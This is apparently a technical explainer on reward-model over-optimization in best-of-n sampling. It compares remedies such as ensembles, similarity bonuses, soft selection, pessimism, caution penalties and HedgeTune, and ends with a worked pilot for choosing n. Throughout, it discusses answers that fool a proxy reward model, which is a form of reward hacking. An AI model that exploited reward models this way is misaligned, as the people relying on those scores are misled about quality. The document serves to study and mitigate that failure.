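An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways to combine the scores. The simplest takes the mean. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The variance-penalized rule takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here are the three rules on invented scores, with λ = 0.5:

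| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 3.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 1.1, 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the first because one extreme score is enough to raise the average. The other two rules avoid that mistake. All three rank the last answer highest, since no way of combining the scores can reveal an error that every model makes.

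The experiment used a Pythia generator with 1.4 billion parameters and, in the main test, five reward models with 44 million parameters each. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels, and best-of-n went up to 12,500 samples. At 12,500 samples, the ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher (70% in the abstract) when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Scores did not fall under the worst-case and variance-penalized rules with either kind of label, but they did fall under the mean rule with noisy labels.

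These percentages compare results at the largest n, so they combine any increase in the peak score with the decline avoided after it. Still, gold scores did not fall through 12,500 samples, which is good evidence that the two conservative rules work in this setting. Ensembles of four and five reward models did about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three. The conservative rules also helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the generator.

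The worst-case rule prevents over-optimization as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overrate the answer in question. But all five members of these ensembles started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples, so they could easily all overrate the same answers.

In the three-class example, suppose one in ten fooling answers fools every member of the ensemble. The worst-case rule then cuts the fooling rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. As calculated earlier, this barely moves the peak but makes the fall ten times slower, so the ensemble delays the fall without preventing it. *Helping or Herding?* reaches a similar conclusion in its subtitle, "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

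The main cost is scoring every candidate five times. Training is fairly cheap, because each member is a fine-tuned copy of an existing model.

### A bonus for typical answers

Jinnai and colleagues kept a single reward model and added a bonus for answers that resemble the other candidates. Their regularized best-of-n returns the answer with the highest value of

score + β × (average similarity to all n candidates).

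Similarity is the cosine between two sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The rule is the same as best-of-n when β = 0. As β grows very large, the reward model has almost no effect and the rule returns the most central answer in the pool. The rule is based on the assumption that the reward model's worst errors are on answers far from that center.

Jinnai and colleagues also tried a more obvious measure of how unusual an answer is, the generator's own probability for it, as in a KL penalty. In most cases this didn't improve on best-of-n. The probabilities of whole texts vary enormously, and "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as completely different responses, although their embeddings are close together.

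Tests of regularized best-of-n used up to 128 responses from Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B, on AlpacaFarm and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The three proxy reward models were weak, and their rank correlations with the gold model on AlpacaFarm were 0.32 to 0.40. Regularized best-of-n had higher gold scores than both best-of-n and the most central answer in most settings, but no human judges evaluated the responses.

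The best β varied from 0.05 to 20 across the reward models and prompts, so it has to be tuned. Jinnai and colleagues chose it using gold scores on 1,000 development prompts, though a later analysis suggested that about ten prompts are enough. Tuning still needs some access to true quality, which the proxy score is meant to replace.

Jinnai and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, because the number of comparisons between candidates grows with n². Yu and colleagues call this impractical for even moderate n. But cosine similarity doesn't require comparing every pair. If every embedding has length 1, an answer's average similarity to the pool is the dot product of its embedding with the pool's mean embedding. The mean only has to be computed once, so the computation grows in proportion to n.

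The bonus also has a maximum size, which is a more serious limitation. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the bonuses of two answers can't differ by more than 2β. With β = 0.5, any answer that leads by more than one point on the proxy score wins, however strange it is. If the reward model's scores have no upper limit, a large enough error in an answer's favor will always outweigh the bonus. And on a hard problem where most solutions make the same mistake, the bonus favors answers near the center of the pool, which are likely to share that mistake.

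### Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores

*Soft best-of-n* draws the winner at random. Candidate i, with score rᵢ, wins with probability

e^(rᵢ/T) / (e^(r₁/T) + … + e^(rₙ/T)).

T is the temperature, measured in the same units as the scores. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n, and as T grows, it becomes a random pick. On the five solutions to the Jeff and Brad problem, best-of-5 always returns the wrong answer, 400 dollars. The softened rule gives the correct answer 21% of the time at T = 0.1 and 45% of the time at T = 0.5, compared with 40% for a random pick. Softening therefore helps only a little here, while weighted voting was right every time.

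Soft best-of-n helps more when fooling answers are rare. If the scores are bounded, then as n grows with T fixed, it approaches a limit in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/T) and then rescaled. In that limit, fooling answers are more common than correct ones only if they score higher by more than T × log(p/e), where p and e are the shares of correct and fooling answers. In the three-class example, log(p/e) is about 6, so fooling answers would need a lead of more than about 0.6 at T = 0.1, or 0.06 at T = 0.01.

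The temperature has to be large compared with the reward model's errors at the top of the ranking, which are the hardest to measure. A wrong temperature can also do a lot of harm because the weighting is exponential. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the probabilities of selecting a higher-scoring candidate and a lower-scoring one.

### Pessimism, with a guarantee

Huang and colleagues asked how well any selection rule could do with a reward model of a given accuracy. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between score and true quality on the generator's ordinary answers. Now take some better distribution of answers that selection might aim for. Its *coverage coefficient* is

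C = the average, over answers from the target distribution, of (probability under the target)/(probability under the generator).

If the target is a random correct answer and the generator is right 2% of the time, every correct answer is 50 times as likely under the target as under the generator, so C = 50.

The coverage coefficient C limits how much the reward model's errors can grow under selection. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on answers from any distribution is at most ε√C, with C calculated for that distribution. For best-of-n without tied scores, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so this bound grows roughly in proportion to √n.

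A simple case shows that a loss of this size can happen. Nearly all answers are equally good and have accurate scores. The rest, a share of 1/n, are worse by an amount D but score slightly higher. The root-mean-square error ε is then about D/√n, so D is about ε√n. Best-of-n draws at least one bad answer about 63% of the time and returns one whenever it does, so the average loss is about 0.63 × ε√n. With ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.06 at n = 100 and 0.32 at n = 2,500.

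Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, so best-of-n provably degrades in the worst case. That worst case is different for each n, because the bad answers must occur with a probability of about 1/n. The theorem doesn't predict that accuracy will fall for any particular reward model.

They also prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible rule even with the best choice of n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed distance from the target is the cube root of Cε² for best-of-n and the square root for the best possible rule. If Cε² is 0.005, these distances are about 0.17 and 0.07.

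Their own rule, *InferenceTimePessimism*, has a setting β for caution that is separate from n. It works as follows:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the amounts by which scores exceed λ, averaged over all n answers with zero for those below it, equal β.
3. Go through a fresh set of n answers in order, and accept each one with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score. Never accept an answer that scores below λ.
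4. Return the first accepted answer. If none is accepted, return one more random sample.

On the five solutions, with scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, take β = 0.18 and R = 1. The cutoff is then 0.4, because the excesses of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 add up to 0.9, and 0.9/5 = 0.18. The rule accepts the three highest-scoring solutions with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the generator keeps writing these five solutions equally often, half of the accepted answers are 80 and half are 400. (The experiments reused one set of samples for both stages.)

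An answer's chance of being returned rises in a straight line with its score, where soft best-of-n uses an exponential. To see the difference, give the fooling answers in the three-class example a score of 0.9, the correct ones 0.8 and the plainly wrong ones 0.2. These are the accuracies that the two rules approach as n grows:

| T or β | Soft best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
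| 0.01 | 1.8% | 98.8% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 89.8% |

Best-of-n approaches 0% on the same scores. With the straight line, a setting that is too small does much less harm, and the rule also takes fewer samples. Huang and colleagues note that using rejection sampling to reproduce the exponential weights can take a number of samples that grows like e^(R/β), while their rule needs roughly R/β. With R/β = 10, that is about 22,000 samples against about ten, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

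The guarantee is that, for large enough n, the rule's distance from the target is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The middle term is the loss due to caution, and the last is the remaining risk from scoring errors. Setting β to ε/√C balances them, and the bound then matches the best possible rate. No term grows with n. But the ideal β depends on ε and C, which nobody knows in practice.

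Huang and colleagues explain in a footnote to the paper that the guarantee only stops accuracy from dropping below the bound, so accuracy can still decline with n if it starts out better than the bound. They leave out this qualification in their plain-language summary, where they write that with this method "adding more compute never hurts quality".

The table compares the rule with best-of-8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator. The figures are relative changes in accuracy from a single sample.

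| Benchmark and rule | OASST | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| GSM8K, pessimism | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6% | +7.6% | +25.4% | +16.2% |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7% | +14.3% | +24.5% | +21.1% |
| MATH, best-of-n | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
| MATH, pessimism | +3.4% | +18.4% | +41.5% | +26.7% |

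MMLU here means only its mathematics and chemistry questions. Only the difference on GSM8K with OASST is clearly larger than the stated uncertainty. In that case pessimism avoided the loss but ended less than 1% above a single sample, so with this reward model the scores mostly had little effect on its selections. The comparison also favors pessimism because it used the best β for each combination, while best-of-n used a fixed n of 8,192.

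Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because answers are graded simply as right or wrong. If the target is a random correct answer, every correct answer is 1/p times as likely under the target as under the original model, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to the best possible rule. They expect a clearer advantage over best-of-n under finer measures of quality, such as whether a whole proof is correct, but they didn't test this.

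### Caution

Yu and colleagues consider that rule too conservative. It keeps the whole distribution of returned answers close to the generator's, so it limits all unusual answers equally, including unusually good ones. Their alternative, called *caution*, subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score.

The penalty comes from a second network, the predictor. Yu and colleagues take the numbers that the reward model computes at one of its inner layers and train the predictor to reproduce them from the prompt and the answer. The training answers are the generator's own solutions to the GSM8K training problems, with no correctness labels. The predictor should then do well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones. Its squared error is the penalty, and the rule returns the answer with the highest

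score − λ × penalty,

after rescaling both to the same spread. The extra work per candidate is about the same as scoring it once more.

The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that encourages exploration by giving an agent a bonus for reaching states where its predictor has a high error. Here, a high error is a reason to distrust the score.

The table gives peak accuracy and then accuracy at n = 512, in percent, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model.

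| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised the peak by 3.3 points and cut the later fall from almost 8 points to 1.5. This is better evidence than most, because caution improves on the results at both the best n and the largest n. Yu and colleagues describe the GSM8K curve with caution as rising throughout, but their own table shows the drop of 1.5 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, accuracy with caution still fell by 7.5 points.

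The last column shows that ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar answer worked best, better than the method itself, on the two benchmarks that the predictor never saw in training. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model becomes unreliable on harder problems. If so, the best fix on those problems is to drop the reward model, and a system would need a way to detect them.

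The gains from caution, like the fall, may come partly from formatting. In the laundry problem described earlier, caution moved the wrong solution that OASST ranked first down to 996th out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues think the solution was probably penalized because it didn't follow the requested answer format. In another problem, about counting the rodents in three cages of 10 hamsters and three cages of 5 guinea pigs, a short, correct and properly formatted solution of 45 moved from 976th to first. If the marking program rejects badly formatted answers, a penalty that detects bad formatting will raise accuracy without any better judgment of the mathematics. Marking the same answers with a program that is more lenient about formatting would show how much of the gain remains.

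Accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% for caution, but never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own inner layer. A lower training error isn't a sign of a better penalty. Full-size predictors reproduced the target about twice as accurately as small ones but led to lower accuracy in selection, probably because they also learned to reproduce the target well on strange answers.

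Caution has no general performance guarantee like the one for InferenceTimePessimism. It returns the answer with the highest adjusted score, and a wrong answer that looks familiar gets almost no penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that it beats best-of-n by a margin that grows with n, but only in a simplified model with linear rewards and several further conditions. Their main results don't include InferenceTimePessimism as a baseline. The charge that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative is based mainly on the earlier experiments, where it seldom did better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

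### A random pick from the top of the ranking

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that earlier theory was wrong to measure average true quality, which is hard to interpret for chat, where people only say which of two responses is better. They instead use the *win rate*, the chance that the returned answer beats a fresh sample from the generator, with ties counting as half a win. They measure the reward model's error by how often its ranking of two random answers differs from their ranking by true quality.

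Under win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any rule can be, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. The earlier worst cases relied on rare answers that are much worse than their scores suggest. These cases do less damage under win rate because a terrible answer and a slightly inferior one both count as one loss. Whether that is an advantage depends on the use. For a system that might occasionally give dangerous advice, how bad the worst answers are matters a great deal, and win rate doesn't measure that.

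Best-of-n still over-optimizes under win rate when n is too large, because the error term in its guarantee grows in proportion to n. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing n answers, ranking them by score, and returning a random one from the top n/M (rounded up). For large n, no answer becomes more than M times as likely as it was before selection. The error term is then proportional to M, and the only term that involves n is 1/n, which shrinks as n grows.

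Sriraman and Block's rule needs no cutoff calculation or extra training, and like best-of-n, it uses only the order of the scores. InferenceTimePessimism depends on the sizes of the scores, and Sriraman and Block prove that when performance is measured by win rate, it can do worse than their rule by any factor, even with the best β.

In the three-class example, accuracy for large n is the share of correct answers in the top slice, the highest-ranked 1/M of all answers:

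| M | 40% correct, 0.1% fooling | 2% correct, 0.1% fooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 99.75% | 5% |
| 10 | 99% | 20% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Best-of-n peaks at 98.6% on the easier problem and 82% on the harder one. With M = 50, the new rule picks at random from the top 2% of answers. It does slightly worse on the easier problem and 13 points better on the harder one. It does well because its pick has the same average rank as the winner of best-of-99, but the very highest-scoring answers are only 50 times as likely as in a single draw, rather than 99 times.

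However, a badly chosen M is as harmful as a badly chosen n. With M = 1,000, the rule returns only answers that fool the reward model once n is large. Its guarantee still holds, because a guarantee that doesn't get worse with n can still be too weak to be useful at any n.

Accuracy can fall from an early peak even when the rule keeps it from falling far. Up to n = M, the top slice contains a single answer, so the rule is the same as best-of-n. On the easier problem with M = 50, accuracy reaches 98.6% at n = 12, drops to 95% by n = 50, and doesn't go below 95% after that. Stopping at 12 samples would have given higher accuracy with less computation.

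A proof supports this rule, but no benchmark results do yet. Sriraman and Block themselves expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where a floor isn't required, because M needs tuning just as n does.

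## Choosing how many samples to draw

Each rule in the previous section has a setting to choose, and for plain best-of-n that setting is n. The scores alone aren't enough to find the best n. If we reverse the labels on the top few answers in a scored pool, so that correct ones become wrong and wrong ones correct, the scores and anything calculated from them stay the same, but true quality may now fall as n grows where it used to rise.

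Finding the number of samples beyond which results get worse requires some answers of known quality, which a developer can collect in a trial before deployment. The trial has to exceed that number to find it, but the deployed system doesn't have to.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores can come from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that is too slow for everyday use. The procedure has four steps:

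1. Collect answers and record both scores for each one.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1.
3. Write the average true quality of the selected answer as a function of the setting, and search numerically for the value where its slope is zero.
4. For best-of-n, round that value to the nearest whole number.

For best-of-n, the equation in step 3 is

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

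where r is the rank curve and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The middle factor is positive for percentiles above e^(−1/n) and negative below. Answers above that line become more likely winners when n increases slightly, and answers below it become less likely ones. At n = 12 the line is at the 92nd percentile. In the three-class example with 40% correct and 0.1% fooling answers, the equation becomes 0.999^n · log 0.999 = 0.599^n · log 0.599. Its solution is 12.2, the same peak as before.

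*Best-of-Poisson* makes the number of samples random. It draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one sample, and runs best-of-n with the result. The average number of samples is μ + 1, and the winner's percentile has density (μu + 1)e^(μ(u − 1)). HedgeTune chooses μ by finding where the average of

r(u) · (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1))

under that density is zero.

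Drawing n at random lets the strength of selection change smoothly, because μ doesn't have to be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson also comes very close to the best possible trade-off between the winner's average percentile and KL distance. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that it needs at most 0.007 nats more than the ideal rule. But the percentile is based on the proxy score, so a good trade-off doesn't protect against fooling answers. In the three-class example, Best-of-Poisson peaks at 98.3% accuracy with an average of 14.7 samples, slightly worse than the 98.6% that best-of-n reaches with 12.

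For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and chooses the temperature, applying the exponential weights to percentiles instead of raw scores. It searches for the temperature at which percentile and true quality have zero covariance among the answers the rule would return, averaged over many pools. While the covariance is positive, lowering the temperature improves the result. If the pool is too small for best-of-n to have reached its peak, there may be no temperature that makes the covariance zero, and HedgeTune returns the best one available. The single-peak theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues report that simple estimators became numerically unstable for this method.

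Another weakness of searching for a zero slope is that the slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip. In the earlier example with two separate bands of correct answers, the equation has one solution at the early peak near n = 3 and another at the low point near n = 45. For best-of-n, the developer can easily avoid this problem by using the pooled estimator to calculate the whole curve from the same labeled answers that HedgeTune needs, then picking the highest point.

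### How close HedgeTune came

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues ran HedgeTune on an artificial rank curve proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), where true quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile. HedgeTune found the exact peak for both best-of-n, where 12 and 13 samples tie, and Best-of-Poisson. This confirms that the equations are right, but the curve was known exactly, so the test doesn't show how well HedgeTune works with a limited sample of real answers.

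They also trained 32 small reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Half had clean labels and half had 25% label noise. The generator was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and AlpacaFarm's human-preference reward model supplied the gold scores. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

Over-optimization was worse with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies, true quality fell from the start, so the best n was 1. With others, it fell or stayed level before rising at larger n, so a search for the point of zero slope can pick the wrong n. Where quality rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached about the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n increased.

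The paper doesn't report how far the chosen n was from the best n for these trained reward models. That distance would be most useful if measured on new prompts, since a setting will usually look good on the data used to choose it. HedgeTune was later reported to reduce over-optimization on mathematics, reasoning and human-preference tasks as well.

Labeled answers can also improve the selection rule. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small set of gold or checkable samples to set the weights in an ensemble of generative models and reward models. It reports that the calibrated ensemble kept improving with more samples and beat best-of-n with various reward models.

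### Predicting whether accuracy falls, and where

Gui and colleagues tested a simpler warning sign, the *tail excess*, in their study of 13 reward models. It is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of 32 responses to a prompt, minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts.

The tasks were MATH, GPQA (science questions), MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), MBPP+ (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). If the tail excess was negative on one half of the prompts, the researchers found the n that worked best on that half and used it for the other half. Otherwise they kept n = 32.

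Tail excess was much better at identifying the few cases where a lower n clearly helped than at predicting the size of the improvement, with which it had a rank correlation of only 0.25. Over all 65 combinations of task and reward model, the procedure raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32. On the six with a negative tail excess, all on MBPP+, the gain was 9.2 points. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature gained almost exactly as much on those six, so the choice between the two remedies made little difference once the problem had been identified.

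The rank curve is needed to find where the fall begins, because a negative tail excess doesn't show this. A drop in the rank curve at percentile u has the most effect on the next sample's value when n is about u/(1 − u), so a drop at the 90th percentile matters most near n = 9 and one at the 99th near n = 99.

Gui and colleagues' experiment with the Tulu 3 reward model shows how uncertain the best n can be. When they gave the reward model only the answers, the best n was 3, and every way of smoothing the rank curve gave 3 or 4. When they included the questions, the best n was 68, but the smoothed estimates ranged from 6 to 45. Accuracy with the questions included dropped by only half a point between the measured peak and n = 256, which could easily be chance. The best n is hard to find when the curve is almost flat, but choosing the wrong n then reduces accuracy only slightly.

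Neither method can rule out a drop in accuracy when n exceeds the size of the pool, so it's risky to choose an n larger than any tested in the trial, even if accuracy was rising steadily.

### What reward-model benchmarks can predict

A developer may want to rely on a published benchmark instead of running the trial. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested how well benchmark accuracy predicts the results of selection. It trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the study divided the gain in gold score from selecting with the proxy by the gain from selecting with the gold model.

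A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons, had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. These correlations are high enough to make RewardBench accuracy useful for comparing reward models.

The study also changed the benchmark to see which designs predicted the results best:

- **Prompts.** Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n's results on mathematics prompts. Accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those same results.
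- **Quality of the responses.** For best-of-n, the most informative comparisons were between middling and poor responses. For reinforcement learning, they were between very good and middling ones, probably because it moves the generator further.
- **Source of the responses.** Taking them from the same generator that would later be used did not consistently help.
- **Responses per prompt.** Five responses predicted best-of-n's results slightly better than two, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.64.

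The last difference is smaller than the measurement uncertainty, but other comparisons in the study point the same way. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. More responses per prompt also worked better for best-of-n when the number of human comparisons was fixed, with quickly diminishing returns on a small budget. One likely reason is that five responses provide ten pairs, while two provide only one. Together, the ten pairs show how the reward model orders good, middling and bad answers to the same prompt, and best-of-n depends on that ordering.

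We can't use any of this to find the n at which true quality starts to fall. The gold score barely fell as n grew with one choice of gold model, but it fell for nearly every proxy with another, even though some of the proxies had similar accuracy. The study derives a formula that links accuracy to over-optimization when errors are independent and normally distributed. Under these assumptions, 75% accuracy means that half of the gain in proxy score is a real gain in quality. But true quality never falls under the same assumptions, so the formula can't predict a decline.

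A benchmark that predicted over-optimization perfectly could also be a poor guide to which reward model to use. If a reward model scores at random, the average answer gets neither worse nor better as n grows. A less extreme case uses the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to chat prompts. The first reward model in the earlier worked example has a = 1 and b = 0.2236, and its turnover point is at about 400 samples. A second model with a = 0.4 and b = 0.05 has its turnover point at about 24 million samples. A test that ranked reward models by how late they over-optimize would rank the second model higher, even though it produces a smaller gain at every n from 2 to 60,000. At n = 100, the gain is 1.09 for the first model and 0.58 for the second.

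### A worked pilot

A developer can't get the best n from benchmarks, so they need to run a pilot with the generator, reward model and kind of prompt they will actually use. The following procedure assumes that a program can check the answers.

1. Choose 300 prompts at random from those the system is expected to receive.
2. Generate 256 answers to each, then score and check all 76,800.
3. Use the pooled estimator to calculate a curve for each prompt, and average the 300 curves.
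4. Draw 300 prompts from the pilot at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Average their curves and record the n where the average peaks. Repeat this 2,000 times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of those peaks, and choose n just below it.

Step 4 keeps all the answers to a prompt together, as Gui and colleagues do when they resample. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as 76,800 independent results would make the range much too narrow.

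To see how this works, suppose that 10% of the answers to every prompt are correct. On 60 of the 300 prompts, another 2% are fooling answers, while the other 240 have none. The expected curve is:

| n | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 8 | 55.4% |
| 16 | 77.1% |
| 32 | 87.4% |
| 37 | 87.7% |
| 64 | 85.4% |
| 128 | 81.5% |
| 256 | 80.1% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 37, and resampling would put the peak roughly between 34 and 40. Accuracy then falls 6.2 points by n = 128, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The margin for the accuracy at n = 37 is larger, about 2.5 points. The fall has a smaller margin because both accuracies are measured on the same prompts, so an easy set of prompts raises both and affects the difference less.

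Choosing n = 32 is below the range but loses only 0.3 points of accuracy. Going much lower would be a mistake. Drawing 24 samples, 13 fewer than at the peak, lowers accuracy by 2.7 points, while drawing 50, 13 more than at the peak, lowers it by only 0.8 points. Since overshooting slightly does less harm here than undershooting by the same amount, the reason to stay below the peak is to save computation.

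Real curves are often flatter, so the range can cover most of the values tested. It then makes more sense to choose the smallest n whose accuracy is close to the maximum.

A pilot of this size can also miss rare problems. If only 1% of prompts have answers that fool the reward model, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 5% chance of including none of them. These prompts can change average accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the errors may still be serious if the prompts are important.

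The procedure takes more work for chat, where checking 76,800 answers would require a gold reward model or a great deal of human labor. It also takes more compute for beam search, because the pooled estimator relies on independent answers, so the developer has to rerun the search at every width.

### When the prompts or the generator change

Suppose the developer settles on n = 32 and the system then faces different conditions. The first row of the table repeats the pilot.

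| Conditions in use | Single sample | Accuracy at n = 32 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the pilot | 10% | 87.4% | 87.7% at n = 37 |
| Harder prompts: 2% correct, fooling answers as before | 2% | 43% | Approaches 80% as n grows |
| Harder prompts: 5% correct, 10% fooling on every prompt | 5% | 2.9% | 15.8% at n = 8 |
| Better generator: 40% correct, fooling answers as before | 40% | 90.5% | 95.8% at n = 10 |

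A pilot on prompts that are too easy can therefore lead to a choice of n that is much too small or much too large. In the second row, 32 samples often don't include a correct answer, and the system would do far better with several hundred. In the third row, fooling answers are so common that best-of-32 does worse than a single sample.

The prompts that are simplest to label are probably easier than average, so a pilot can easily include too few hard ones. If it includes some, the developer can calculate separate curves for easy and hard prompts and average them in the proportions expected in use. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the pilot entirely.

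The last row shows that improving the generator can also make the old setting wrong. Correct answers are now common enough that ten samples almost always include one, and the other 22 mainly add chances to draw an answer that fools the reward model. Accuracy at n = 32 is still higher than it was in the pilot, so nobody would notice the missing five points without measuring the curve again.

Gui and colleagues found a much larger difference between real generators. On MBPP+, the tail excess of the reward model Eurus-RM-7B was +13.0 points for programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −12.7 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Between the peak and n = 32, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with Llama and 17.8 points with Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models that had a negative tail excess for some generator on MBPP+ had a positive one for at least one other. A developer who ran the pilot with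 Llama and then switched to Claude 3 Haiku would have had no warning of the 17.8-point fall, even with the same prompts and reward model.
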